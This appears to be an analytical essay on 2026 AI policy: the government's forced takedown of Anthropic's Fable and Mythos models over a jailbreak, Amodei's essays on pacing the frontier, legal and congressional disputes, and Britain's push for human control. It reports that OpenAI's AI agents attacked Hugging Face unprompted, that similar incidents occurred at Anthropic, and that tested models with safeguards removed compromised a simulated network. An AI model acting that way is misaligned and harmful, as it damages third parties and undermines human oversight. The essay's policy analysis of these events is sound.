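Two days after Amodei published his essay, the government showed it could already stop a release. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its partners in Project Glasswing, had raised safety concerns with Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The concerns were about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

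On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get the government's approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The company could face criminal penalties if it disobeyed. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

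Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that people could do much the same with other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). Officials answered that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. They had acted on Anthropic's warning about its own model in April, but in June they thought the company was underestimating the danger and took another technology company's concerns more seriously.

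Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing under his own order ten days earlier, but Lutnick used export controls, a separate power. Axios said Lutnick had "effectively" created a licensing regime that might eventually cover other labs. Anthropic could object without contradicting Amodei's essay, in which he had proposed that independent experts assess a model before the government could block it, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. If Anthropic's source described it accurately, the 90-minute deadline for an unexplained threat came with neither an independent assessment nor those protections.

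Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had by then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners it had vetted. On July 9, as OpenAI released the model widely, Altman said that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say what the changes were, so the public could not judge whether they made the model safer. He had argued against government approval five weeks earlier, but had now accepted something that resembled it in practice.

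### An incident, and a call to slow down

In late July, Altman returned to Washington to preview new models. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. After the visit, Altman said he supported federal legislation.

More than 1,100 lab employees signed an open letter that month about pacing the development of frontier AI. Researchers in Britain had earlier shared their fears with Downing Street's advisers in private. Having so many lab employees speak publicly made it harder for officials to treat the warnings as one chief executive's sales technique.

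Amodei joined the call in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors, making progress much faster. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

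His plan had three stages. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether the lab was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law might otherwise prevent this. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first stage.

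In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He thought an extra year or two would now be extremely useful. Advocates of the 2023 pause could reply that a habit of slowing down is easier to establish before companies have trillions of dollars at stake. But his argument explains why he could sincerely reject a pause in 2023 and want a slowdown in 2026.

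Altman and Musk both responded favorably, and the White House moved partway in the same direction. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it recommended outside evaluators for the whole industry in a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". This was a marked change in language from his July 2025 AI Action Plan, which had not mentioned AGI, but if officials call all AI "super intelligence", the term is weak evidence of whether they expect machines to surpass people.

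In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human direction, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. In June he had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and the last two principles would also let it hold back training. He wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which put him at odds with those in Washington still seeking preemption.

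Anthropic had also begun to slow its own development, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its behavior. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to research better ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs were rarely more than a few months apart.

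Amodei still opposed a complete halt, which he wrote was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential, and thought he claimed, without arguing for it, that all would go well if everyone did their jobs. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

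### Opposition in the courts, Congress and the safety movement

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic continued despite the thaw. By early April, a judge had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, but on April 8 a federal appeals court declined to do the same. The final rulings were also split, partly because the government had used two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked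 the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute shows that if a lab convinces officials that AI is decisive, they may conclude that no private company should be able to limit how the armed forces use it. Ben Landau-Taylor had similarly warned safety advocates that Washington would want powerful AI for military use. The Pentagon may simply have objected to a supplier deciding how it could use a product, which armies rarely allow. Either way, Anthropic's warnings about the power of AI did not win it the Pentagon's trust.

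Members of Congress also sent letters demanding answers. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote one of the angriest to Amodei on October 5, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He cited an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Amodei's own estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". According to Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Moreno called such talk "panic-inducing" and wanted Amodei to emphasize national security instead.

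Amodei in effect answers that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so investing in a careful company might reduce it. This is coherent, but investors must believe that Anthropic reduces the danger, which its critics dispute. Moreno's letter also shows that a lab can get its message to an official without persuading him. Moreno knew the forecasts in detail and treated them as misconduct.

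Others thought the proposals served Anthropic's commercial interests. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that the company needed AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition could produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting Amodei set the pace while he was winning. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

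Karpf has a point about incentives, because the leading lab keeps its lead if every lab slows down by the same amount. The six-week delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic's rivals did not have to match it. However, Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and he gave the reason for it himself. He wanted the government to impose the limits and outsiders to check them, which partly answers the question of who should set the pace, although he would still have written much of the first draft of those limits.

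Some safety advocates had also turned against Anthropic. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and some people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

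This group had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei had signed. In June he had still described Anthropic as one of the "safety advocates". The company also had allies among the advocates, including Brad Carson, whose political group it had funded. By November an official could no longer assume that the labs and the advocates were a single lobby. Their disagreement is weak evidence of where Anthropic's ideas came from, though, since people who learned from the same sources can later disagree.

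### Briefings, tests or advocates?

On November 30, 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain was still waiting to regulate three years after Sunak had said there was no rush.

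The day after Burnham's speech, his government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, unlike the one Mythos had attacked in the spring. Because the tests covered cyberattacks, they support Burnham's general concern better than his specific warning about self-improvement.

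In the United States, Anthropic's briefings and announcement probably did most to start the alarm. The clearest evidence is Vance's change of tone, because his earlier views are on record. In February 2025, he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Fourteen months later, he was warning lab chiefs about hospitals and water plants. He and Bessent had acted by the day of the announcement, before Britain's testers had published anything about the model. Trump's order then dealt only with cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had made vivid.

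CryptoSlate, which is not a strong source on security policy, argued that the official alarm in April rested on Anthropic's own materials. That seems largely right about the public evidence, but some agencies were using Mythos by late April, and the government may have had private results by then. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials and congressional aides also thought the White House was overreacting.

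Tests and incidents mattered more as the year went on. British tests confirmed that both Mythos and OpenAI's models could carry out a long attack. The June restrictions followed a specific bypass, and Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a main reason for slowing down. Such evidence is more persuasive than a forecast because officials can accept it without believing anything about AGI.

The advocates are the least likely to have caused the alarm. Carson welcomed the administration's change of direction in May, but groups like his had opposed its approach for more than a year without changing it. Opponents of regulation reportedly changed the order at the last minute.

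Safety advocates may have done more to shape what alarmed officials could do next. They had argued for government tests since before 2023, and some had worked for or advised the institutes that ran them. Biden's order had also required labs to report their test results. CAISI already had staff and testing agreements when Mythos appeared. Without that earlier work, Bessent might have been just as worried in April but had no one in the Commerce Department to turn to.

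The labs still control much of the evidence that reaches governments. Anthropic decided when to tell officials about Mythos, and CISA could not examine the model when it wanted to. Britain's testers also needed access to the model, and their results changed when they tested a newer version. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it, although METR, an independent evaluation group, later investigated. A lab can also understate a danger, as officials thought Anthropic was doing with the jailbreak in June.

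Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could reduce this dependence, especially if they reported to the government as well as to the lab. Trump's order could reduce it too, since the NSA would have its own measurements. Officials may soon know more about the models than the labs choose to tell them. But the NSA's measurements are classified, so the public has to trust both the officials and the labs.
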